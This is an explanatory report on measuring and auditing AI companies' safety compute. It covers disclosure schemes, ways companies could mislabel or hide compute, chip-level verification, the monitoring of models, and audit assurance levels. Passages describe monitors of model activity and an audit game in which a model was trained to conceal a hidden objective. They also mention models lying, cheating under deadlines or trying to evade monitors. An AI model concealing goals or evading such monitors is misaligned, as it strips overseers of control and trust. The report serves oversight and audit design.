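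Dean and Larsen suggest using both AI and human reviewers to sort jobs. Even a low AI error rate could noticeably inflate the safety figure, because there is much more capabilities work than safety work to mislabel. If the AI wrongly marked 2 percent of the invented company's 84 capabilities units as safety, reported safety compute would rise from 6 units to almost 7.7, an increase of 28 percent. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate work that AI produced, according to Business Today.

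### Running a monitor and doing research on one

Monitoring can use far more compute than a safety experiment because it has to run all the time. In OpenAI's new system, small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI says the amount of compute needed varies substantially from one workload to another.

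The roughly 20 percent overhead that OpenAI reported in August applies only to the inference being monitored. Reinforcement learning alternates between inference, in which the model attempts a task many times, and updates to the model's weights. If a run uses 70 units of compute on attempts and 30 on updates, monitoring the attempts adds 14 units, not 20.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all inference in which Astra uses tools, and for reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools if the model is at least as capable as its Sol model. The company did not say how much of its total compute that covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* nevertheless treated the overhead as a fifth of a computing cluster. If a cluster uses 100 units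 of compute, and 25 of them are monitored inference, a 20 percent overhead adds 5 units, which is less than 5 percent of the new total. This overhead is also unrelated to the 20 percent of compute that OpenAI pledged to safety research in 2023.

Designing a better detector is research, but running the finished detector on every job is part of operations, and the compute it uses grows with the amount of work monitored. Suppose a company spends 50 units of compute on inference during training, 10 on monitoring that inference, and 5 on safety research. If it doubles that inference, the monitoring doubles to 20 units. A budget that combined monitoring and research would show safety compute rising from 15 to 25 units, even though the safety researchers still had only 5.

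According to The Next Web, an OpenAI spokesperson said the monitoring cost reflected internal research and that customers would not have to pay for it. The spokesperson may only have meant that the monitored jobs are research jobs, but the same wording in a compute budget would count monitoring as research rather than as a safeguard.

In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, safeguard classifiers use 4 percent of a company's compute, and research that barely affects capabilities uses another 4 percent. Combining the two figures would make the research effort look twice as large. Separate figures also let readers see whether monitoring keeps pace with training. If training compute doubles and monitoring compute stays flat, the company may have found a monitor that needs less compute, or it may be leaving more of its training unmonitored.

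### What accounting rules can settle

Casper and colleagues wrote their accounting principles for laws that impose stricter requirements once the cost or compute behind a model passes a threshold. They propose seven:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer spends on a project, including discarded attempts.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer gets free from others.
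3. Let developers exempt activities whose only purpose is to reduce risks to society.
4. Allow reasonable estimates where precise figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Under such laws, developers gain by making a project look small. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that V3 learned from.

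A safety budget reverses the incentive, because the company wants its safety work to look large. If a safety team spends 3 units of compute studying a model that took 500 units to train, a rule that counts all the compute behind a project might let the company claim 503. A safety budget therefore needs to count only the compute that the safety project adds, a rule that Casper and colleagues did not need for their purpose.

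Casper and colleagues come closest to defining safety work in their exemption for reducing risks. Besides tests for national security risks, their examples are filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data and training models to refuse criminal requests. The work must not enhance capabilities as a side effect, and a developer may have to justify rigorously, in a report that auditors can check, the claim that it doesn't. They ask for this because they expect some "safetywashing", in which a developer presents capabilities work as safety work.

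Rules like these can settle many of the questions in advance. They can define the denominator, require monitoring to be reported on a separate line, specify whether mixed work counts, and assign the jobs an agent starts to that agent's project. They can also cover how to divide a shared training run and when to restate an old figure. Two accountants with the same records and the same project labels should then arrive at the same percentage.

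Labelling compute as safety work will still take judgment. Suppose a team wants to train a model to explain its reasoning more clearly. The safety staff want this because it would make the model easier to monitor, and the product staff because customers like clear explanations. A reviewer cannot tell from the code and the GPU-hours which reason persuaded the company to approve the project. The reviewer has to guess whether the project would have gone ahead without the safety argument, and whether it will also help later models reason better. Casper and colleagues accept that such grey areas are inevitable, for instance when basic research produces a technique that a developer uses only later.

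A company can at least make these judgments easier to challenge by writing down each project's purpose before the work starts and naming the person who chose the label. An outsider could then sort a sample of the projects without seeing the company's labels. If the outsider and the company disagreed on projects worth 2 of the 6 safety units, readers would know that a change from 6 to 7 percent may not be meaningful.

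### Whether a compute share measures effort

Even a company that classifies every job correctly may publish a misleading safety share, because good safety research can need less compute than bad. Suppose the invented company's safety team learns to run its tests with half the compute, and 3 of its 6 units go to capabilities research instead. The safety share falls from 6 to 3 percent, although the team accomplishes as much as before.

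Some safety projects use very little compute. Nine AI agents carried out an open-ended safety project for roughly $18,000 in compute, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 9,000 GPU-hours. A company with a billion GPU-hours of research compute could run more than 1,100 such projects with 1 percent of it.

Efficiency gains in capabilities research can also distort the comparison. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The employee, writing in a personal capacity, argued that compute alone is a poor measure for pacing because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If the invented company's capabilities researchers learned to do twice as much with their 84 units,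 the safety share would stay at 6 percent while safety work fell further behind.

Compute still limits what researchers can find out. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot learn which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress in AI software is proportional to

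(labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45,

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. METR had estimated that AI itself was responsible for 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Once Tadepalli allowed for the company's likely increase in research compute, AI's share fell below 50 percent.

The formula describes AI software in general and may not hold for safety research. If it did, halving a safety team's compute would slow its progress by about 27 percent, and the team would need about 76 percent more labour to make up the loss. A team that mostly reads code would lose much less, while one that trains its own models might have to stop.

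The objection is therefore strongest when people use the share to rank companies or judge the quality of their research. It is weaker when they use it to check a promise or to notice that a safety team may be losing its compute. If the share halves in a quarter, an outsider can ask whether the team became more efficient or lost its chips. A more efficient team should have finished about as many experiments as before, whereas a team that lost its chips will probably have postponed some and had requests for compute refused.

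Publishing safety spending in money as well as GPU-hours would also help. Casper and colleagues want separate thresholds for cost and compute because data from people is expensive but needs no compute, whereas machines can produce data cheaply using a lot of compute. Safety work varies in the same way. Hiring 50 experts to attack a model by hand for a month could cost a company hundreds of thousands of dollars in fees, but the experts might use too few GPU-hours to change the percentage of compute that counts as safety work.

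## Checking a company's compute records

Clear accounting rules are of little use if the underlying records are wrong. In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a way for a company to build records that an outsider can check, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD). An AI company would regularly publish how it had divided its compute, and an independent auditor would verify the figures.

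Dean and Larsen designed VCAD for pacing AI development. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. A company that had promised its safety researchers a tenth of its compute could also use the same records to show that it had kept the promise. Dean and Larsen published the proposal quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they are not very confident in any particular detail.

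### From a log of jobs to a published total

The company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the chip type and the time. Entries for research jobs must also give the job's owner, code and datasets, and link to the AI agent that started the job and to any jobs that the job started. Entries for customers' requests also give the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the exchange feeds into training. An entry for a monitor also links to the jobs it watches.

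The links let an auditor follow work that no person launched directly. If an agent on a safety project starts 400 experiments overnight, the auditor can trace each one back to the agent and read the agent's instructions.

Companies probably have much of this information already. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) expects them to track compute meticulously, because they have to control costs and reserve hardware months ahead for large training runs. It considers sorting the uses harder. Anthropic may be a partial exception. In its registration statement, quoted in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the company says it plans and assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". That may describe how Anthropic manages its costs rather than what its software records, since the company published a breakdown of its research compute for one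 week in July.

Next, the company converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the result a lot. Suppose a safety team uses 100 hours on H100s, while the rest of the company uses 400 hours on a newer chip. If one newer chip counts as two H100s, the safety team's share is 100 out of 900, or 11 percent. If it counts as four, the share falls to 100 out of 1,700, or 6 percent. Both ratios might be defensible, because a new chip can be four times as fast at one task and only twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would let readers redo the calculation.

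The company then sorts the jobs by purpose and estimates how much compute stood idle. Idle compute includes spare chips kept to replace broken ones, machines under repair, and new racks not yet in use. The table shows the proposal's two example disclosures.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
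| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Research that barely affects capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A model's answers to customers can become training data for the next model, so the examples count the customer work that produces this data as capabilities work. That brings the capabilities total to 66 percent without pacing and 20 percent with it. Of the 46 points that pacing frees, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers and 7 to research that barely affects capabilities.

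The company might publish such a breakdown every two weeks, along with the method, the estimated error rate, and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 of the projects not classified as capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. Outside researchers could then object if a project labelled as safety work looked like ordinary model improvement.

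Dean and Larsen want the disclosure to go through a channel that punishes false statements. They would start with the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, and later move to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. They expect this to prompt a lot of internal checking, because chief executives and directors would want to be sure they weren't signing something false.

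### How a company could misreport

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) says an auditor must verify that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company is not using other compute out of the auditor's sight. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, the research group that also published Dean and Larsen's proposal, so his support for VCAD is not an independent endorsement.

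The simplest way to misreport visible compute is to label it falsely. A team trying to improve a model's mathematics might describe the project as research on honest reasoning. A reviewer can compare the label with the code and data, ask the staff what they were trying to find out, and see who used the results. If the project's only result was a higher mathematics score in the next model, the label was probably wrong.

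A company could also hide research among customers' requests. Some customers pay for an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers, so the proposed log would hold no transcript of these exchanges. A research team could open what looks like a customer account with zero data retention and use it to run thousands of coding agents. The log could accurately record the account, the model and the number of tokens without revealing the research. To catch this, the auditor could compare the accounts with the heaviest use against payments from real customers. The company would need to explain any account that used 2 million GPU-hours without a payment, or whose bills the company itself had paid.

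A company can also hide research by labeling it as monitoring, because both can consist of a model reading transcripts. The auditor can compare the compute used by the monitor with the compute used by the work it monitors. In an illustrative log from Dean and Larsen, a batch of customer requests with 41 million tokens uses 310 GPU-hours, and a monitor that reads the same number of tokens uses 8 hours on a different chip. If the monitor had used 800 hours, the auditor should ask what else it was doing. The auditor should also find out where the monitor's output goes. A program that sends alerts to the security staff is a monitor, but if the training team uses its scores to reward better answers, it is helping to train the next model.

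A company can also leave compute out of its records. It might rent chips through a subsidiary and never log the jobs, or list working chips as idle. Lifland adds that the company could do its research with a rival's publicly available models. The work would then appear only in the rival's log, as serving a customer.

Dean and Larsen worry most about false labels and compute outside the company, partly because both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. A manager whose team has nearly reached its cap may sincerely decide that a doubtful project counts as safety, and the next manager may do the same. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state explicitly in each disclosure that they are doing neither. A company could still lie, but it would find it harder to claim later that it had misunderstood the rules.

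### What a sample of jobs can reveal

An auditor cannot read a log with millions of entries, but can closely examine a random sample. Each job's chance of being selected should be proportional to the GPU-hours it used. Suppose a single mislabelled training run used 2 percent of a company's GPU-hours but appears as one line among 100,000. If every line is equally likely to be selected, 150 draws will almost certainly miss it. If the auditor instead picks 150 GPU-hours at random and looks up the job that used each one, the run will come up about three times on average.

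The chance of catching false labels depends on three numbers. Let q be the share of GPU-hours with a false label, r the probability that reviewers recognise a false label when they see one, and n the number of entries drawn. A single draw exposes the problem with probability qr, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − qr)^n. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

1 − (1 − qr)^n.

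| Mislabelled share (q) | Chance of recognition (r) | Entries drawn (n) | Chance of at least one detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 150 | 95% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 150 | 78% |
| 2% | 0.5 | 300 | 95% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 150 | 26% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 150 | 53% |

If reviewers recognise only half the false labels, the auditor can compensate by drawing twice as many entries, but only if each false label gives the reviewers a new chance to notice the problem. A company might use the same cover story for every mislabelled job, and reviewers who believed it once would probably believe it every time. If the reviewers have a 50 percent chance of seeing through the story, an auditor who draws 150 entries will detect the problem about 48 percent of the time, and drawing more can't raise that above 50 percent. Adding a reviewer from a different field, or a former employee, might then improve detection more than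 drawing another thousand entries.

The auditor can also detect more false labels by sampling where the company has most reason to mislabel. Suppose that research labelled as barely affecting capabilities takes 4 percent of all compute, as in the first example disclosure, and that a quarter of it is really capabilities work, or 1 percent of the company's compute. An auditor who draws 30 entries from the whole log and recognises every false label has about a 26 percent chance of detecting any. Drawing the 30 entries only from those with the safety label raises the chance to more than 99.9 percent, or to about 98 percent if reviewers recognise only half the false labels. The 30 project descriptions in the proposed disclosure could be a strong check on a safety budget, provided that they are accurate.

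A detection does not prove that the company cheated, because staff also make honest mistakes. A 2 percent rate of honest errors would produce a detection as often as a 2 percent rate of deliberate ones. The direction of the errors is only weak evidence of cheating, since honest errors also tend to inflate the safety figure. The auditor therefore has to examine how each label was assigned.

Reviewers also need to check more entries to measure the error rate than to detect errors. If they find 3 false labels among 150, their best estimate is 2 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to nearly 6 percent. They would need a larger or better targeted sample to check a company's claim that it uses 5 percent of its compute for safety.

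### Compute that is missing from the log

An auditor who samples log entries cannot find a job that has no entry. If a company leaves 10,000 chips out of its log, the remaining entries may all be accurate, and the auditor could check every one without error and still find nothing wrong.

The auditor needs a separate count of the chips. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks, and its log has to account for all of them, including idle time. If the entries total only 30.2 million, the log is missing the equivalent of about 10,000 chips. The count could come from serial numbers at the data centres, which the auditor would compare with the manufacturers' sales records. The count would need frequent updates. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how the growth of compute affects agreements to slow AI, assumes that installed compute doubles every six months.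 At that rate, half the chips in a July inventory would have arrived since January.

Electricity use provides a rougher check. A chip that is training a model draws much more power than an idle one, so a meter could show that a hall full of supposedly idle chips had been running. Without access to the meters, outsiders can make only broad estimates. According to ServerNews' *Американские ЦОД гиперскейл-уровня уже потребляют электроэнергию как целые штаты*, Harvard researchers estimated that 403 large American data centres consumed 68 to 99 terawatt-hours over a year, based on the centres' electrical capacity and assumptions about how heavily their owners used them. Their data did not let them separate AI from other computing, and the range is wide enough that a company could hide a lot of research within it.

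For rented chips, the auditor can use cloud invoices, which should state the hours because a bill in dollars can be misleading when prices change. *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, in Hindustan Times, cites SemiAnalysis figures showing that the price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60 percent in a year. A bill of $16 million would cover 8 million GPU-hours at $2 each, but only 5 million at $3.20. The auditor can also ask the cloud provider to confirm the hours directly, much as a financial auditor asks a bank to confirm a balance. The auditor should also check payments to other AI companies, since they may show that researchers are using a rival's models.

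An auditor can ask only the suppliers it knows about, and the chip shortage has led AI companies to some unusual ones. Hindustan Times reported that a company that finds computing power for others came across AI servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. A large company could not hide much of its compute in such places. Two percent of the fleet that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI at the end of 2025 would be 34,000 H100-equivalents, and 2 percent of its 1.9 gigawatts would be 38 megawatts, which would require a substantial data centre. A few hundred chips would be much easier to hide and might be enough to test a new training method.

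### The estimate of 6 percent error

Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give companies strong reasons to evade it. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant adversarial pressure. The 6 percent figure is an estimate for a proposed audit, not a measured error rate.

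Checking labels may be the easier part of meeting such a limit. If a company had mislabelled 6 percent of its GPU-hours, reviewers checking a sample of 150 entries would have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false label, even if they recognised only one in three. This assumes that the company does not know in advance which entries the auditor will draw, and that no single cover story would fool the reviewers every time.

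The 6 percent limit also has to cover compute that the auditor misses. If the auditor overlooks 5 percent of the company's chips, only about one percentage point remains for all other errors combined. Staying within the limit therefore requires a nearly complete inventory of the company's chips and some way to detect research on other companies' models.

Auditors and companies would also have to agree in advance on how to classify mixed-purpose work, because better records cannot resolve a disagreement over definitions.

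How much a 6 percent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. If it means 6 points of all compute, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities could be using 26 percent, almost a third more than it claimed. If it means 6 percent of the reported amount, the true figure would be only 21.2 percent. Even the larger error might not ruin a pacing agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that, for models of a given ability, the pace of research grows with the square root of the compute used for it. On that assumption, using 26 percent of compute instead of 20 percent would speed up research by about 14 percent.

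Checking a safety budget requires much greater accuracy. In the first example disclosure, research that barely affects capabilities takes 4 percent of compute, so an error of 6 percentage points would exceed the whole amount. An auditor could confirm that a company had roughly kept to a cap on capabilities research and still be unable to tell whether it had done any safety research.

An auditor who only needs to check a safety pledge has an easier job. Suppose a company has promised 10 million GPU-hours for safety research. The auditor needs to confirm that the company ran the listed safety jobs, that they used the stated hours, and that they are labelled correctly. Leaving other chips out of the log would not help the company keep this promise. It would help slightly with a percentage pledge. A company that hid a tenth of its compute, all of it capabilities work, could raise its reported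 safety share from 4 to about 4.4 percent. Mislabelling another 4 percent of its compute as safety research would double the share. When checking a safety pledge, an auditor with limited time should therefore spend most of it on the labels.

### Checking without trusting the company's records

The checks described so far all depend on logs that the company's own software produces. A company trying to deceive the auditor could alter these logs or write false ones that add up. A clean audit deserves more confidence if the auditor could have detected such deception, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues grade audits with their AI Assurance Levels.

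Much of the research on this problem concerns treaties. States that agree to limit AI cannot take one another's records on trust, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether each side can tell if the others comply. A national regulator's job is easier when an AI company rents its chips, because the cloud provider can confirm some of what the company reports. However, some of the largest cloud providers have a conflict of interest because they own stakes in the AI companies they serve.

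One technical approach is attested hardware, in which a protected part of the chip holds a secret key. When the chip starts a job, the protected part computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with the key. An auditor can then check the signature against the manufacturer's public records. A valid signature is good evidence that a genuine chip loaded that exact software. The auditor learns the fingerprint and which chip produced it, but not the customer's data or the model's weights.

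A program's fingerprint is most informative when the program does only one thing. A general training program has the same fingerprint whether it trains a model on chess games or on biology papers, so the chip's signature would also have to cover the data and the settings. The auditor will not receive any signatures from a chip that the company never declared.

Some current chips, including the H100, can sign reports of this kind. Cloud customers mainly use this feature to confirm that the provider cannot read their data. Checking an AI company is harder because the company may have the chips in its own building for years and could open them. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secret keys from supposedly secure processors that they had physical access to. Some proposals would add a tamper-resistant guarantee processor, whose design anyone could inspect, to AI hardware, but this would not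 help with the millions of chips already in use.

The working paper *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another approach, in which devices called network taps monitor the cables between machines and capture evidence of the jobs that ran. The evidence contains business secrets and customers' data, so the company keeps it and gives the auditor only signed hashes. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Nobody can practically reconstruct the file from the hash alone.

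Weeks later, the auditor picks some of the hashes at random. The company must load the corresponding evidence into a secure computer that both sides trust, and the computer outputs only what they agreed beforehand to disclose. It might confirm, for example, that a stretch of traffic came from a particular model answering customers. If the company has altered the evidence since it handed over the hash, the evidence will not match the hash.

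This shows that the company is presenting the same evidence the taps captured. The check reveals little beyond the agreed disclosure, although the timing and volume of the hashes may reveal how busy the data centre was. The taps would miss work on undeclared machines, and possibly small jobs that stay inside one server, where the chips can exchange data without using the cables. The auditor also has to be sure that nobody has bypassed the taps. The method has the considerable advantage of not requiring a new generation of AI chips, but both sides still have to agree on the taps and the secure computer.

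The auditor can also repeat part of the computation. During a training run, the company regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and gives the auditor hashes of the checkpoint, code and data. The auditor picks one stretch of the run, loads the starting checkpoint into a trusted facility, and runs the declared code on the declared data. If the result matches the next checkpoint, the company has very probably described that stretch correctly. Repeating the stretch also shows the auditor roughly how much compute it should have taken, so the auditor could catch a company that claimed 5 million GPU-hours for a run that needed 2 million.

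The facility has to handle the weights, the code and the training data, which are among the company's most valuable secrets. The auditor might learn only whether the results matched, but the company would have to trust the facility not to leak anything else.

Repeating enough of a run to detect a false account can take a lot of compute. Suppose a company divides a run into 1,000 equal stretches and gives a false account of 20 of them. To have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one of those 20, the auditor would have to repeat nearly 140 stretches, using about 14 percent of the original compute. If the run were divided into 100,000 stretches and the same share were false, the auditor would have to repeat only about 150, using roughly 0.15 percent of the compute, but the company would have to store or reconstruct 100 times as many checkpoints.

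An honest company may also fail to reproduce its own results. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and thousands of chips do not always finish in the same order. In training, these small differences can grow from one step to the next. The auditor may have to accept results that are close but not identical, which gives a dishonest company some room to cheat. Reproducing a model's answers is easier. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, designed the code that runs its V4 model to give the same output every time.

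A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need for a trusted facility, because it shows mathematically that a computation followed the declared steps without revealing the data. Researchers still have to solve many problems before they could use such proofs on a large training run.

Opinions differ on how soon any of this will be usable. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes in his survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. He expects a treaty signed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The two assessments are compatible if the first is about a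 company that cooperates and the second is about a state that is trying to cheat. An auditor could start reading logs, invoices and chip counts soon, but a complete system that works without trusting the company would take longer.

### Whether a verified job was safety research

These methods do not make mixed-purpose work easier to label. If a safety team and a product team both want a model that finds errors in code, an auditor could use attestation to confirm which program ran, network taps to confirm which machines took part, and a repeat of part of the run to confirm the data and the result. This evidence would be the same whichever team had ordered the work.

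The technical methods are better at separating broad types of computation. During training, many chips exchange updates in regular bursts, while a model that serves customers handles a stream of mostly separate requests. A rule that needs only this distinction would be easier to enforce. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes one option, a temporary pause on improving models during which companies must use all their compute for inference. But reinforcement learning also consists largely of inference, so an auditor would still have to check that the requests came from real customers.

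*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* predicts that checking only the amount of training compute, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to stop covert AI development, since these figures give little information about whether anyone is complying. The split is even less informative about a safety budget, because safety researchers both train models and run them.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would enforce limits on the scale of training by tracking chips and verifying their use, and would stop dangerous research partly through legal prohibitions. That division seems sensible, because an inspector can count chips much more reliably than they can infer what a researcher hopes to learn from them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* also acknowledges that enforcing its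 proposed rules would require a meaningful distinction between safety and capabilities research.

Verified evidence can still help people make that distinction. A reviewer who reads a project's code in a secure facility could be confident that the company actually ran it, rather than a version tidied up for the audit. The facility could also run an AI classifier on the code and data and release only the label, which would protect the company's secrets. The classifier might still be wrong, so the auditor would need to test it on projects that experts had already labeled.

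Hashes can also help an auditor trace what the company did with a project's results. If a dataset from a safety project has the same hash as one in the training data for the next flagship model, the auditor has good reason to question the safety label. The company could avoid a match by changing the file slightly, so the auditor would also have to look for near-copies. Neither check would catch a researcher who discovers a better training method during a safety project and tells a colleague about it in conversation, because there would be no file to compare.

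## What auditors need to see

Compute records show what ran and for how long. Auditors need other evidence to learn why the company ran it, what staff found and whether anyone acted on the result. Usually only the company can supply that evidence.

### What each kind of access can check

Each kind of access in the table lets an auditor check a claim that they would otherwise have to take on trust.

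| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | The ability to send requests and read the answers | The released model refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus |
| Weights and internals | The trained model itself and its internal activity | The company's detector can tell from that activity when the model is lying |
| Training data and checkpoints | The training material and saved copies of the model from earlier stages | The company removed recipes for nerve agents before training began |
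| Compute allocation | Records of which jobs used which chips | The company has trained no other large model since the last audit |
| Incident logs | Alerts and reports of things that went wrong | No model has tried to evade its monitor during internal use |
| Governance records | Minutes, release checklists and decision logs | The safety committee approved the release in advance |
| Staff interviews | Private conversations with the people who do the work | Safety staff can object to a release without harming their careers |

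Most audits start with a system's outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls access to outputs the necessary minimum, since it shows how the whole system behaves and requires no expertise in its inner workings. But the auditor learns only how the system responds to the requests they tried. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the settings tested.

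The version of the model the auditor can query also matters. Customers use one trained to refuse dangerous requests, often with filters around it. If that version doesn't explain how to attack a power station, the auditor can't tell whether the model is unable to or whether its training or the filters blocked the answer. A version without the refusals would help the auditor find out.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors need more than a model's outputs. With access to the weights, they can attack the model more strongly, study its internal activity, and train it further to see which abilities emerge. Code, documents and the company's own test results help them decide where to look. For example, if an internal report mentions that a coding model cheated when short of time, auditors can test it under short deadlines.

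Auditors call access to outputs alone "black-box" and access to a model's internals "white-box", but these labels are ambiguous. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, white-box access typically excludes the training data, while Brundage and colleagues define it to include the data. An audit contract should therefore list the items the auditor can access.

Interviews and records are most useful together. A release checklist may have all the right signatures, but an engineer might mention that people usually sign it the week after the release, and the auditor can then check the times in the log. Staff may withhold information in interviews. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list several reasons, including fear of retaliation, high pay, and worries about breaching a confidentiality agreement.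 They suggest private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers.

### How much deeper access helps

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then asked teams that did not know the objective to find it. According to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but the team that could only query the model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses, did not.

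A blind test like this has an advantage over a real audit, because the organisers know the right answer and can mark the teams' work. The result is good evidence that deeper access can expose something that is hard to find from outputs alone. It doesn't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, since the successful team had both. The team limited to the API failed, but a more skilled team, or one with more time, might have found the objective that way.

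The teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor at a company may be looking for a problem that does not exist. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results in such games can vary significantly with how the researchers trained the model. It is unclear whether a tool that finds a planted behaviour would find one that arose by accident in training.

Goyal and colleagues examined access more systematically by building neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internals the auditors could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were, using size as the measure of compute. They compared performance on three tasks.

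The first task was to estimate how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups of people. More queries and compute helped more than deeper access did. The second was to detect whether a developer had cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input, and access to the model's internals was decisive. The third was to detect lies by four language models. Access to a single internal layer was crucial, while more data and compute helped modestly. When the auditor's training examples did not include the kind of lie being tested, more access did not always help, but more compute still did.

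These results suggest that auditors and companies have some room to bargain over access. A company that won't show an auditor its model's internals could offer many more queries instead. That might be a fair exchange if the auditor is measuring bias, but not if the auditor suspects the company of faking answers. But the experiments were much simpler than a real audit. The first two tasks used small models that the researchers had trained themselves, and in all three the auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which an auditor looking for deception in a new model may not have.

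### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor who spent three weeks querying a chatbot and one who spent three years inside the company can both report that they found no serious problem. Brundage and colleagues designed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such findings apart. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's findings deserve, not how favorable they are, so an AAL-3 audit could find with high confidence that a company's safeguards are very poor.

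| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | What the auditor assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs from several versions of one system, with filters on and off; some internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says is true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | A partial view of internals; samples of logs; compute records; safety cases; interviews across the company | The samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
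| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Weights, training data, any process or decision, and continuous monitoring | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography |

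Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty.

Suppose a company says it tested a model for dangerous hacking skills and released the model only after it passed. An AAL-1 auditor can run separate tests and report finding no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor can also spot obvious conflicts between the company's policy and its paperwork. But if the paperwork is false but consistent, the auditor will probably believe it.

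At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the release followed the rules, and confirms that customers are using the model the company tested. This would probably expose a company that ran a test five times and published the best result, but it could miss a second model that the company didn't disclose. An AAL-3 auditor watches major training runs and releases as they happen and can use compute accounts to rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant to remain reliable even if the company forges records and tampers with the monitoring equipment.

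The big change therefore comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but are less likely to catch fraud, so an AAL-2 audit is much less useful to someone who thinks a company is lying than to someone who thinks it is disorganised.

Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take many claims about compute on trust. For an auditor checking a compute budget, the allocation records provided at AAL-2 may be enough to confirm that the jobs counted toward a pledge of 10 million GPU-hours ran and were labeled correctly. Confirming that the company has no large hidden training run requires the fuller accounts and monitoring available at AAL-3.

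Higher levels also cover more of the company, because an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the overall danger. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. A public chatbot might pass every test while an internal research model with wider permissions has no monitor. Or the company might give the chatbot good filters but secure its weights poorly, in which case a thief could copy the weights and run the model without the filters the auditor had tested.

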